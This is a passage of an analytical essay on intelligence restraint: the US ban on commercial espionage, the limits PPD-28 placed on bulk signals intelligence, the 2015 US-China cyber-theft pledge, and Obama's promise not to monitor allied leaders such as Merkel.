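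Pastor's worry about giving away easy gestures also looks reasonable in hindsight. Tarnoff and Pastor (1980) reported in *Cuban Discussions* that Cuban officials were reluctant to discuss migration unless Washington would negotiate over the overflights, the trade embargo and the American naval base at Guantánamo. Cuba was now asking for something that Carter had given it in 1977 without asking for anything in return. But it also wanted the other two concessions, and its leaders had insisted throughout 1977 that the embargo came first, so an offer to stop the flights alone would probably not have achieved much.

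## The American rule against stealing trade secrets for companies

Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, considered abandoning the American policy of not spying for private companies. He asked what could count as a national security matter if the economy did not. His senior staff objected strongly and he dropped the idea, according to Rascoff's *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*.

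The policy allows American agencies to steal economic secrets to inform or protect their own government. It bans commercial espionage, which is spying on foreign firms to give American firms a competitive advantage. This restraint has no single target and has lasted about fifty years. No foreign government can check why an American agency stole a document or who read it afterward, whereas Cuba could list the dates of American spy flights.

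### From custom to written policy

The question first came up under President Richard Nixon, when Japanese carmakers began to threaten American ones. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board agreed that American companies needed help, but thought it inappropriate for the government to share this kind of intelligence with them.

The end of the Cold War reopened the debate, because the intelligence agencies had lost their main target. In a speech prepared for Detroit business leaders in April 1992, CIA director Robert Gates said that nearly 40 percent of the government's new intelligence requirements were economic, according to a Cato Institute essay opposing the shift. But Gates ruled out spying for companies, quoting one of his officers as "prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company."

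Some members of Congress were dissatisfied. At an August 1993 hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, published as *Economic Intelligence* (1994), the committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, asked why American agencies should be more reluctant than foreign ones to pass on useful information. Howard Metzenbaum asked which companies would receive the secrets and predicted that agents would let them slip at cocktail parties. Max Baucus opposed spying on foreign firms, but he was angry about a French document that allegedly targeted 49 American companies and wanted the United States to be ready to retaliate in kind. A Boeing vice president testified that his company did not need its competitors' secrets and wanted only protection from foreign spies.

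In *Government Spying for Commercial Gain*, an article in the CIA's journal, Burton also warned that companies left out of the program would sue, that a multinational might pass the secrets to its divisions abroad, and that government help could discourage innovation. The Soviet Union had spied on Western industry for decades and still fell behind. Burton preferred a treaty in which each signatory promised not to spy on the others for commercial gain.

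No such treaty followed, but the United States kept its own rule. The Clinton administration reaffirmed it in 1993 after a review, and a bipartisan commission agreed in 1996. The rule was still only a policy that officials described in speeches and testimony.

### The clause in PPD-28

The rule first gained legal force in January 2014, in section 1(c) of the Obama administration's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities*, better known as PPD-28. The section allows agencies to collect "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" only for reasons of national security, whether America's own or that of a partner or ally. It bars them from collecting such information to give American companies and industries a commercial "competitive advantage."

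Footnote 4 of PPD-28 narrows the ban by listing purposes that do not count as competitive advantage, such as identifying violations of trade rules or sanctions, or "government influence or direction." An agency may therefore read a foreign company's mail to find out whether its government is secretly subsidizing it, even if an American competitor would benefit from the answer.

The clause restricts the purpose of spying, not the target. An agency could lawfully steal a jet engine design to judge how well a foreign air force's planes will fly, but not to improve an American manufacturer's engines. PPD-28 covers only signals intelligence, so when a human agent steals the design, the rule still depends on officials' public statements. In October 2022 the White House carried the clause over almost unchanged into Executive Order 14086.

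### How much the rule leaves open

Bribery is the exception that American officials have defended most openly. In 2000 the European Parliament published a report by the journalist Duncan Campbell on Echelon, an American-led eavesdropping network, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was stealing their companies' technology. James Woolsey, who had run the CIA early in the Clinton administration, replied in a Wall Street Journal article, *Why We Spy on Our Allies* (Woolsey, 2000). He admitted the spying and told Europeans that "we have spied on you because you bribe." He pointed out that Campbell's report named only two European companies as targets, Thomson-CSF in Brazil and Airbus in Saudi Arabia, and that both cases involved alleged bribes.

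At a press briefing ten days earlier, published as *Intelligence Gathering and Democracies*, Woolsey (2000) had explained what happened when the CIA discovered a bribe. The CIA told the State Department, and an ambassador or senior official then told the government awarding the contract that the United States knew about the bribe. That government might choose the best bid or split the contract. The American bidder never learned why it had won. This procedure is consistent with the rule as Woolsey described it, but the American company still gets a contract it might otherwise have lost.

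Woolsey named two other reasons for stealing secrets from foreign companies. The United States wanted to see whether sanctions on countries such as Iraq and Serbia were working, and to follow sales of dual-use technology, such as supercomputers and some chemicals, which has ordinary commercial uses but can also help make weapons of mass destruction. He added that about 95 percent of American economic intelligence came from open sources.

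Trade negotiations are a larger gap in the rule. When a Brazilian reporter asked Woolsey whether the government could use stolen commercial information in a trade dispute, he said he could not rule out that it had. In a well-known earlier case, intelligence officers briefed the US trade representative, Mickey Kantor, every morning during the 1995 talks with Japan over cars, according to the South China Morning Post's *US spied on Japan car pact*, which relied on a New York Times report. The officers drew on the CIA's Tokyo station and NSA eavesdropping, including intercepted conversations between Japan's trade minister and car executives. Inter Press Service reported an allegation that a CIA agent had paid a French contact about $100 a time for information on France's positions in world trade talks.

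Americans were also targets of this kind of spying. American executives told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that they expected eavesdropping in Japan, and one company's security team had found a listening device in a hotel room's electrical outlet.

In September 2013, a disclosure about Brazil's majority state-owned oil company, Petrobras, put the energy industry at the center of the argument. The Brazilian TV program *Fantástico* showed an NSA slide, leaked by Edward Snowden, that named Petrobras as a target alongside Google, the French foreign ministry and the Swift bank-transfer network. The company was developing huge oil discoveries deep under the Atlantic. President Dilma Rousseff said that if the report was true, the motive must have been "economic and strategic," according to The Register's *Brazilian TV show accuses NSA of spying on oil firm* (2013).

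The program did not establish when the NSA had spied on Petrobras, what it had taken or what it was looking for (Watts, 2013, *NSA accused of spying on Brazilian oil company Petrobras*). Former Petrobras directors speculated that the agency wanted deep-sea drilling technology. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, replied that the United States collected economic information partly for early warning of financial crises, but did not steal trade secrets for American companies or give them the intelligence it collected.

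The slide does not contradict Clapper, because it doesn't show that an American oil company received anything. But Rousseff's objection didn't depend on whether one had. The American rule would allow studying Petrobras to forecast oil supplies or understand Brazil's plans, and doing so would still give the United States an economic advantage over Brazil. The NSA had made matters worse in late August by telling the Washington Post that the Defense Department did not engage in "economic espionage" at all. The agency presumably meant commercial espionage, but few foreigners would have read the statement that way.

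Rascoff notes that a government that considers a strong domestic industry essential to national security can also describe help for that industry's companies as security policy. Burton, too, had accepted that defense contractors might receive intelligence for a weapons project. The rule is therefore weakest for advanced technology, where the secrets are often worth the most, and clearest for ordinary consumer goods.

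### A sacrifice or a convenient rule

There is a good case that the United States is giving something up. It probably has the most powerful intelligence agencies in the world, and most other governments that could steal trade secrets for their companies appear to do so. Gates said that the United States was "nearly alone" in its restraint. Michael Hayden, another former CIA director, counted only four other countries that followed a similar rule, presumably Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners.

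The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks the rule simply suits the United States. American companies have many secrets to lose and would gain little from stealing foreign ones, so a ban on commercial espionage protects them while giving up little. The United States is also especially good at the kinds of economic spying the rule permits. Goldsmith (2015), in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage*, quotes a 1990s NSA estimate that signals intelligence had been worth tens of billions of dollars to American industry over several years.

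Woolsey's defense of the rule supports Goldsmith's argument. Woolsey told Europeans that most of their technology "just isn't worth our stealing," which is a reason for restraint only as long as it remains true.

Recent evidence suggests that the United States has a great deal to lose from economic espionage. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, used publicly disclosed cases from 1995 to 2024 to compare American companies before and after they were spied on. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years, while companies that spies had targeted without success showed no such decline. Exports from the targeted industries fell by 60 percent over a decade. Disclosed cases may be unusually serious, so the average theft may do less harm. The figures also do not measure how much American companies would gain from stolen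 secrets, since a victim's loss need not equal the thief's profit.

Rascoff accepts part of Goldsmith's argument but doubts that it fully explains the rule. If the rule merely served countries with valuable secrets, other rich countries should have adopted it too, and the United States should have dropped it when Japanese competition was at its strongest. He thinks the CIA's culture mattered more, because its officers saw themselves as serving the nation and looked down on work for profit. The rule may also have protected the agency from pressure by the companies it would have helped. He finds the common argument that officials could never choose fairly between American companies less convincing, because Boeing had no significant American competitor in its main business.

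Self-interest and professional pride could easily both have been reasons for the rule. CIA officers disliked commercial espionage, and American companies such as Boeing, a leading exporter, were not asking for it. Nobody has measured what the United States gave up by following the rule, but for these reasons it was probably not much in the 1990s.

Foreign governments had little reason to see the American rule as a form of restraint. A Chinese official said at talks in Washington that Americans treat military espionage as heroic and economic espionage as a crime, but "in China the line is not so clear." Goldsmith (2013), in *Why the USG Complaints Against Chinese Economic Cyber-Snooping Are So Weak*, argued that American efforts to help Chinese citizens evade internet censorship alarmed Beijing as much as the theft of trade secrets alarmed Washington. He suggested that the United States consider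 which of its own activities it would limit in exchange for Chinese concessions. He also wrote that he had never seen an explanation of the American principle that would convince anyone outside the United States.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Peter Swire on Economic Espionage* summarizes one possible explanation for the rule, from the law professor Peter Swire. He argues that protecting trade secrets promotes innovation in general, because trade secrets encourage companies to invest in new technology before they can patent it. This is a reasonable argument for a worldwide rule, but a country trying to catch up may still prefer to copy technology now and protect secrets later.

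### Pressure on China

By 2013 the United States had followed its rule for decades without persuading China to adopt it. The American government then began to make Chinese theft more costly. The following steps come mostly from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by an American security company:

- In February 2013, Mandiant, a security firm that FireEye later bought, publicly traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army.
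- In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers. They were the first foreign government personnel it had charged with commercial cyber espionage.
- In August 2014 it indicted Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of data on American military aircraft.
- In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions for serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets.
- By September 2015 newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before President Xi Jinping's visit, Obama told business leaders that the planned measures would show China that Washington was not just "mildly upset."

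Snowden's disclosures interrupted this campaign in the summer of 2013 by drawing attention to American spying just as Obama was preparing to confront Xi about Chinese hacking. China's state-run *Global Times* accused the United States of hypocrisy. The American government also did not always observe its own distinction. The aircraft in Su Bin's case included the F-22 and F-35 fighters, and the American rule would allow the United States to steal the plans of Chinese fighters.

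On September 25, 2015, Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not carry out or knowingly support the "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. The promise was mutual, but Obama had already forbidden this kind of theft in PPD-28, so only China was agreeing to change its behavior. The agreement did not cover thefts by employees or human agents. It also did not ban the collection of economic intelligence, and The Diplomat's *What US Experts Get Wrong About Economic Espionage* (2015) corrected commentators who thought it did.

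China made a similar commitment to Britain in October. Rascoff lists Germany as well, but Baker (2025) is less sure in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* In November the G20 condemned cyber theft committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." A State Department official had used nearly the same words in Senate testimony that year. The United States had thus persuaded other governments to endorse its distinction, at least formally.

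### Whether the hacking stopped

FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, using its investigations of break-ins and data from its customers' networks. It counted a compromise each time a group entered a victim's network from outside. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, 182 of them at American organizations and the rest in 25 other countries.

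The monthly number of active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye tracked about 60 to 70 active groups in 2013, but saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan from September 2015 to June 2016. In *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

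The promise is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because compromises began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. They fell again shortly before Xi's visit, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. The indictment of the army officers in May 2014 fits the start of the decline better, but so do changes inside China, where Xi was centralizing the country's military hackers and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. FireEye attributed the decline to these reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and did not try to separate their effects.

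Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, suspects that corruption played a large part. He thinks Chinese generals had been selling stolen secrets to the highest bidder and that American complaints led Xi to discover it, though he admits he may be wrong. His theory would explain why China moved the work from the army to its Ministry of State Security.

Some of the decline may not have been real. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported a widespread belief that Chinese groups had become harder to detect. They had probably also begun choosing targets more carefully instead of taking everything they could reach. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters that one group had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to Russia and other former Soviet republics (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in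 the US*, 2016).

FireEye's count was also only an indirect measure of compliance, because it included break-ins at government bodies and thefts for military purposes, which the agreement allowed. FireEye often could not tell how China would use the stolen data. Data on navigation technology, for example, could help either an army or a company. In April and May 2016, three groups were still breaking into companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye did not see them steal anything.

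American officials were skeptical from the start. In November 2015, the government's top counterintelligence officer said nothing had changed since the agreement. Goldsmith wrote in 2018 that Chinese commercial cyber theft "never came close to ceasing," and Baker agreed in 2025, adding that neither China nor the G20 had renewed its pledge. He also cited a survey in which half of the known cases of Chinese spying on the United States sought commercial secrets. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a tougher policy toward China, described continuing theft through hacking, Chinese companies and insiders, and considered insiders the most damaging. The 2015 promise did not cover insiders, so their thefts are not evidence that China broke it, but they show how little it protected American companies.

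China probably did reduce its noisiest hacking of American companies for a time, but it did not give up commercial espionage.

### Restraint or pressure

In the payoff table used earlier, a state gains a point by spying on one that refrains. American restraint did not depend on what China did, so it gave China no reason to give up that point. Baucus's threat to retaliate in kind would have made the restraint conditional, but the United States never adopted the threat as policy.

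Sanctions and indictments work differently. If the United States detects Chinese spying with chance p and imposes a penalty of F points, China is better off refraining when p × F is greater than 1. At a detection rate of one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten points. China could respond to such a threat by spying less or by hiding its spying better, which would lower p, and the record after 2014 contains signs of both.

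Pressure therefore explains the 2015 promise better than restraint does, though restraint may have helped a little by giving American negotiators a position they could defend. In July 2015 the Obama administration decided not to blame China publicly for a huge theft of government data, partly because American officials saw it as the sort of spying that states normally do. The administration could demand an end to commercial espionage without asking China to accept a limit that the United States rejected for itself. But such consistency was not essential, as Rascoff observes, since the United States routinely prosecutes foreign spies for doing what its own spies do abroad.

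China mostly ignored American restraint. It gained a great deal from stealing American secrets, but it could have stolen them whatever the United States did. To exploit the restraint, China would have had to benefit from its own companies' secrets being safe, and until recently those companies had relatively little that American competitors needed.

The United States gives up more by following the rule as China's technology advances. Baker cites an assessment that China now leads the world in five technologies, including drones and solar panels, and is competitive in seven more. He would let American agencies share commercial secrets with companies in industries that China has targeted, starting with defense contractors, if the companies obtain security clearances and accept limits on foreign investment. His account of the Chinese generals points to a risk in this plan, because American intelligence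 officers would also learn what stolen secrets are worth.

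## What PPD-28 restricted in 2014

The trade-secrets clause is one paragraph of PPD-28, and most of the directive concerns the personal data of foreigners, which American agencies collect in huge quantities while looking for other information. President Obama limited how the agencies could use such data and how long they could keep it, but he did not order them to stop collecting it.

### The costs of exposure

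In June 2013, newspapers began reporting on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The public learned, for example, that the NSA had a database of the locations of hundreds of millions of mobile phones outside the United States. Obama responded on January 17, 2014, with a speech at the Justice Department and with PPD-28. *Fixing PPD-28* (Machtiger, 2021) calls the speech unprecedented simply because an American president was discussing signals intelligence in public. Obama was also responding to recommendations from a presidential review group, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's 2014 briefing, *Progress Report on Intelligence Community Implementation of Safeguards for Personal Information*.

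In the directive's opening paragraphs, the Obama administration named four things that the exposure of spying programs could damage:

- relations with other nations, including their help with law enforcement and counterterrorism
- American economic interests, because foreigners might lose trust in American companies and their governments might be less willing to share data
- the credibility of the American commitment to an open and secure internet
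- intelligence sources and methods

The directive also says that people of every nationality should be treated with dignity and have legitimate privacy interests. But foreigners had the same interests in 2012, when the American government had not yet published any safeguards for those it spied on abroad, so the exposure of its spying explains the timing better than this principle does. Exposure also explains what Obama hoped to gain. None of the gains on the list depends on a rival spying less, so the directive could succeed even if China and Russia ignored it.

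### Six uses for bulk data

Bulk collection means gathering large quantities of signals data without using identifiers or search terms to select targets. An agency that copies every email crossing a cable is collecting in bulk, while one that copies only the emails sent to a suspect's address is not. Under PPD-28, agencies could use data collected in bulk only to detect and counter:

1. espionage and other threats and activities that foreign powers direct against the United States and its interests
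2. terrorism
3. the development, possession, spread or use of weapons of mass destruction
4. cybersecurity threats
5. threats to American or allied forces and other personnel
6. transnational crime, including illicit finance and sanctions evasion related to the other purposes

Agencies could not use the data to suppress dissent, to disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, race, gender, sexual orientation or religion, or to help American companies compete. The national security adviser had to lead a review of the six purposes at least once a year and recommend any changes to the president.

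These limits applied only once an agency had the data. The directive accepts that the United States must sometimes collect in bulk, because dangerous messages travel over the same networks as ordinary ones. PPD-28 also called for a study of alternatives, and a National Research Council committee of technical experts found that no software could fully replace bulk collection for answering questions about the past. If an agency collects only on known targets and identifies a new suspect in June, it may have no record of whom he was writing to in January.

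PPD-28 classed collection as targeted rather than bulk if an agency used a search term, however much the term caught. Machtiger points out that a term could be as broad as "Russia." If such a term brought in a million emails, of which a thousand involved people the agency was watching, the collection would still be targeted and the six-purpose limit would not apply. The technical committee proposed calling collection "bulk" whenever a significant portion of the data had nothing to do with current targets, which would include the million emails. NSA's *PPD-28 Section 4 Procedures* (2015) call for terms that focus on specific targets or topics. This should rule out the broadest searches, although one example of a specific topic in the procedures is the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

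### Foreigners' data and the five-year limit

PPD-28 also extended to foreigners some of the protections that Americans already had. An agency could keep or share a foreigner's personal information only if section 2.3 of Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, allowed it to do the same with comparable information about an American. If nobody had determined that the information met this standard, the agency had to delete it after five years.

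The same standard protects foreigners much less than Americans. Section 2.3 lets agencies keep foreign intelligence, which the order defines to include information about the activities of "foreign persons." Read literally, this definition covers a German's dinner plans but not an American's. Machtiger concludes that almost any foreign communication could qualify.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, partly closed this gap. It told them to share a foreigner's personal information only if it related to an authorized intelligence requirement, and not merely because the person was foreign. This guidance appears in the *Report to the President on the Implementation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent watchdog within the government.

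Snowden's influence is clearest in the rules on priorities. Every year, the heads of agencies had to review what they were using signals intelligence to find out and advise the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) whether to continue. They had to weigh the value of the intelligence against the risks of collecting it, including the damage to diplomacy and intelligence sharing if a program became public. If an agency seriously mishandled a foreigner's data, the DNI also had to consider telling that person's government.

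### Ways around the limits

PPD-28 required agencies to protect everyone's personal information equally, but only "to the maximum extent feasible consistent with the national security." An agency could therefore treat foreigners' data differently if it could give a security reason.

The DNI could also extend the five-year limit. An agency had to apply in writing, with a senior official's approval, and explain why it needed the data. It also had to keep the request as narrow as possible and include its privacy official's views.

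Another exception covered bulk data that an agency acquired temporarily to help it collect on particular targets. Some such exception is unavoidable, because a computer cannot pick one person's emails out of a cable without scanning other people's. The NSA applied the exception to this filtering and to searches for useful new signals, not to intelligence analysis of bulk metadata, such as records of who contacted whom. But PPD-28 does not define "temporarily," which Machtiger notes could mean anything from fractions of a second to years.

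A classified annex added rules for reviewing sensitive targets. Outsiders cannot tell which targets received this review or how often officials rejected a target. Neither the annex nor the yearly review of priorities applied to covert action, human intelligence operations, military operations in areas of active hostilities, or some FBI investigations.

The agencies added exceptions of their own. For encrypted messages, the NSA started counting the five-year retention period only when it had made them readable. This exception, which PPD-28 does not mention, matters more as more people encrypt their messages. The NSA could also depart from its procedures in extraordinary circumstances, after consulting ODNI, the Justice Department and the Defense Department, or without consulting them in an emergency. The CIA's rule was looser, according to Lawfare's *NSA, CIA, and FBI Implementation of PPD-28*.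 The agency's director had to notify ODNI and the Justice Department of a departure, but had to consult them beforehand only if practicable.

Finally, Congress never wrote the directive into law, so a president could change or revoke all of it without asking Congress. The Trump administration reviewed PPD-28 in 2017 and kept it. President Biden replaced most of it in October 2022, as the White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* records.

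### One email, before and after

Suppose an engineer in Portugal emails a Turkish company about industrial valves, and the NSA copies the message in bulk from a cable. The table compares how the agency could treat it in early 2013 and two years later. The earlier rulebook, NSA's *Legal Compliance and U.S. Persons Minimization Procedures* (2011), was written to protect the rights of Americans, so the 2013 column relies mostly on what NSA staff told PCLOB about their usual practice.

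| Stage | Early 2013 | Early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The NSA can copy the email in bulk. | The NSA can still copy it in bulk, but must use search terms to narrow collection "whenever practicable." |
| Search | In practice, analysts look only for specific foreign targets or topics, and use bulk data only for the six purposes. | Written rules require analysts to search for foreign intelligence and limit bulk data to the six purposes. |
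| Storage | The NSA normally deletes an unevaluated email within five years, but can extend this itself. | The same limit applies, but only the DNI or a designee can extend it. |
| Sharing | The NSA can report what the email says if its foreign intelligence mission requires this. | The NSA can report it if it relates to an authorized intelligence requirement, a crime or a threat to someone's safety. |

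What the NSA can do with the email depends heavily on whether an analyst finds it interesting. If the NSA intercepted it on March 1, 2015, and nobody evaluated it, the agency would have to delete it by March 1, 2020. If the engineer had encrypted it and the NSA first read it in March 2021, the five-year limit would run until March 2026. But if an analyst found the email in a search for nuclear suppliers and decided that the valves were meant for a uranium enrichment plant, the NSA could share its contents and keep the original indefinitely.

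An American engineer would still have more protection at the last stage. The NSA could include an American's personal information in a report only if readers needed it to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. It could include the Portuguese engineer's information as long as it was "related to" an authorized requirement. PCLOB noticed the difference, but the government blacked out the passage that follows, so it is unclear how the NSA justified the difference.

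Even before PPD-28, the NSA had generally applied the five-year limit to all unevaluated messages, because it had never been able to sort them reliably by nationality and any of them might contain information about an American. PPD-28 changed who approved extensions. PCLOB found that the NSA had previously approved its own.

### What the oversight board found

PCLOB's members unanimously adopted their review on December 14, 2016, but the public could not read it for almost two years. Savage (2018) writes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board releases PPD-28 surveillance report* that the board released a partly redacted version in response to a records request he made as a reporter in spring 2017.

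The board based its review on classified briefings, talks with the agencies, their written policies and public comments. It took no position on whether PPD-28 was a good policy. Much of what it reported about earlier practice came from the agencies themselves, including the NSA's statement that it had already been using bulk data only for the six purposes. The NSA had some reason to say this, because it made the agency look careful before the Snowden leaks as well as after, but the statement is easy to believe because the purposes are so broad.

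The CIA may have changed more. It told the board that it had not needed to alter its rules for sharing foreigners' information. But it did start requiring analysts to design their searches to find relevant intelligence and to minimize how much irrelevant personal information they saw. The government blacked out most of the description of the CIA's earlier practice, but one surviving fragment begins "in the past, CIA would also," which suggests that the agency had once searched bulk data more freely.

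The board mainly criticized the fact that nobody had defined "signals intelligence." One senior official described it to board members as "what the NSA does when the NSA does it," but PPD-28 applied to every intelligence agency, and each had to decide which of its activities counted. The FBI insisted that it did no signals intelligence. It still applied PPD-28 to data collected under Section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad from within the United States, because a footnote in the directive mentions the FBI. The FBI did not apply PPD-28 to data from surveillance that required a court to find probable cause against an individual, but the NSA did.

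Such disagreements matter when agencies share data, because an agency may follow its own rules and still break the ones that came with the data. PCLOB recommended common criteria for what PPD-28 covered. According to its *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022), the government had adopted that recommendation only in part by August 2022.

The review also seems to have missed a problem at the FBI. Machtiger compared the FBI's published PPD-28 procedures with its separate rules for Section 702 data. Under the Section 702 rules, a senior official at FBI headquarters could extend the five-year limit without a decision by the DNI. The FBI could also keep some information for ten years even after reviewing it and finding no apparent intelligence value or evidence of a crime. Machtiger suspects that the FBI had forgotten what PPD-28 required, not that it was hiding anything. A foreign government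 that read only the FBI's public PPD-28 procedures would have thought its citizens were better protected than they were.

### How much changed

Civil-liberties groups saw the review as proof that PPD-28 had done little. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Gorski (2018) argued in *Secret Government Report Shows Gaping Holes in Privacy Protections From U.S. Surveillance* that agencies had mostly written down what they were already doing. She called the six purposes "broad and elastic." The government had said something similar in its own defense in July 2014, when ODNI described conducting signals intelligence only for authorized intelligence purposes as "longstanding practice."

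Some writers more sympathetic to the agencies agreed that the practical effect was small. Machtiger quotes Goldsmith, who thought the directive lacked "sharp teeth" and probably would not materially affect collection, although it had reportedly been burdensome to implement. Benjamin Wittes, a writer on national security law, thought the bulk-data limits would trouble only an agency collecting for no discernible reason.

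James Dempsey and Patricia Wald, two board members, defended PPD-28 in a separate statement as a "milestone." They argued that it was the first directive to write down significant limits on spying that affected foreigners abroad, and that respect for foreigners' privacy supported American leadership and commerce. A written rule that matches current practice doesn't reduce spying, but it makes future expansion harder. Before 2014, the NSA could have started using bulk data for a seventh purpose without telling the public, whereas afterward it would have needed a change to a presidential directive. Auditors also had a text to check the agency's work against.

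The declassified review has no figures on how much data the agencies collected in bulk before or after PPD-28. Without them, nobody outside the government can say whether the preference for targeted collection reduced the total.

At the end of 2016, the Obama administration also loosened a limit on data sharing. The NSA had previously reviewed intercepted communications and removed some sensitive data before sharing them. New rules allowed it to share raw communications with the other intelligence agencies, including some that had never handled such data. Gorski feared a dramatic expansion, but PCLOB reported that the government approved the first program under these rules only in March 2022, for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps. The program began operating that August.

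### What intelligence it cost

Two other board members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins, worried instead that agencies were going too far in applying PPD-28 because they felt they had to find something to apply it to. ODNI had encouraged a broad reading by telling agencies not to define the protected information too narrowly. Brand and Collins's separate statement dealt mainly with how agencies were carrying out the directive, though they also had "significant reservations" about treating foreigners like Americans in intelligence work.

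Their main example was the CIA, which stored signals intelligence in some of the same systems as information from other sources, such as human agents. PPD-28 covered only the signals intelligence. Where the CIA could not easily separate the two, it sometimes applied the directive to everything in the system. The full board thought this might protect privacy better and be cheaper to manage. Brand and Collins objected that the CIA would delete records the directive was never meant to cover, and that in one system the deletions would begin in two years. They urged the CIA to suspend the five-year rule until it could tell the records apart.

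Brand and Collins had one piece of evidence that the older records were useful. In 2015 the CIA checked how often searches of the system returned data more than five years old. The government blacked out the result, but Brand and Collins concluded that searches would find less if the CIA deleted this data. That is almost certainly true, but a search can return an old record that the analyst doesn't need or could find elsewhere. The CIA did not regularly measure the value of its older records.

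Dempsey and Wald replied that, although nobody was likely to say a set of data would never be useful, the agencies had given the board no measurements of how relevant or effective the old records were. The DNI could also have extended the limit for records the CIA could show it needed.

The complaint that PPD-28 changed too little is mostly about the NSA, and the complaint that it did too much harm to intelligence work is mostly about the CIA. The five-year limit and the six purposes already matched normal practice at the NSA, so the agency can have lost little intelligence because of the directive. The CIA risked losing more, because it was applying the five-year limit to records that PPD-28 did not cover. By 2022 it had placed data officers in the units that used its mixed systems, to work out which time limit applied to each set of records. This should have reduced the unnecessary deletions,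 though it is unclear how many records the CIA had already lost. There is no public evidence that American agencies missed a threat because of PPD-28.

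## The promise not to monitor friendly leaders, and how other governments answered

On the day he issued PPD-28, President Obama also promised that American agencies would not monitor the heads of state and government of close friends and allies "unless there is a compelling national security purpose." He made the promise in his speech at the Justice Department, which the White House published as *President Obama Speaks on U.S. Intelligence Programs*. The public text of PPD-28 doesn't include the promise.

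These governments were more likely than Cuba or China to limit their own spying in return, because they were friends of the United States and several had just complained about being spied on. Germany is the best case to examine, because its chancellor, Angela Merkel, had complained the loudest, and leaks, court cases and a parliamentary inquiry have since revealed an unusual amount about its foreign intelligence service, the BND.

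### Merkel's phone

In October 2013 the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had been monitoring Merkel's mobile phone. The White House replied that it was not monitoring her and would not do so in future, but it did not address past monitoring. "Eavesdropping among friends is simply not done," Merkel said, as translated in *Eavesdropping among friends is okay*, an article on the German technology news site heise. In private she compared the NSA's methods with those of the Stasi, the secret police of East Germany, where she grew up.

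More evidence came from Snowden's documents. The Intercept (2014) described an NSA search system called Nymrod, which looks for named people in intelligence reports and in transcripts of calls, faxes and other messages. Merkel was on a list of 122 foreign leaders, and the system had more than 300 references to her, though these don't show that the NSA recorded 300 of her calls. German prosecutors dropped their investigation of the phone tapping in 2015 because they thought they could not prove it in court. But the White House's careful wording is hard to explain if the NSA had never listened to her calls.

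### Who was covered

Obama did not publish a list of the leaders he meant or say what would count as a compelling purpose. His promise also did not cover officials below those leaders. In the same speech, he said that American agencies would keep gathering information about the intentions of other governments, as every other country's services did, and that the United States would not apologize for being better at it.

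Foreign ministers, advisers and ambassadors therefore remained possible targets. A chancellor has to tell such people what she wants, so the NSA could still learn much of what she thought. In February 2014 the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* reported that the agency had stepped up its surveillance of German ministers to make up for no longer monitoring Merkel. The report relied on one unnamed NSA employee, but such surveillance would not have broken Obama's promise. In December 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Obama had used the promise's exception for national security to keep monitoring the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, during the nuclear talks with Iran.

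The promise was thus small, and Obama did not present it as a way to get similar promises from other governments. He said that "we cannot unilaterally disarm our intelligence agencies." He said foreign intelligence services, including those of some governments that feigned surprise at Snowden's disclosures, were constantly trying to break into American networks, which was why nobody could take an iPhone into the White House Situation Room. He wanted allied leaders to feel that he treated them as partners, and said he would call them if he wanted to know what they thought.

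Obama announced his restraint, as Osgood's method requires, but did not invite a response. Merkel also had no way to check that the NSA had stopped, or to know if it started again.

### The failed agreement and the CIA's pause

Germany had been seeking a mutual promise. In August 2013, two months before the report about Merkel's phone, her chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, announced that Washington had offered an agreement under which the two countries would not spy on each other. By January 2014, German newspapers reported that the talks were close to failure. In May, with Merkel beside him at the White House, Obama said that the United States had no such blanket agreement with any country, and denied that it had offered one to Germany and then withdrawn it. Emails between the two governments, published by German journalists a year later, suggest that American officials had never promised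 one.

Obama had good reason to prefer his own promise to a treaty. He could interpret the promise as he liked, and a special arrangement with Germany would have led other allies to ask for the same. A mutual agreement would also have been awkward for Germany. It later emerged that the BND had been spying on Americans, and such an agreement would have required it to stop.

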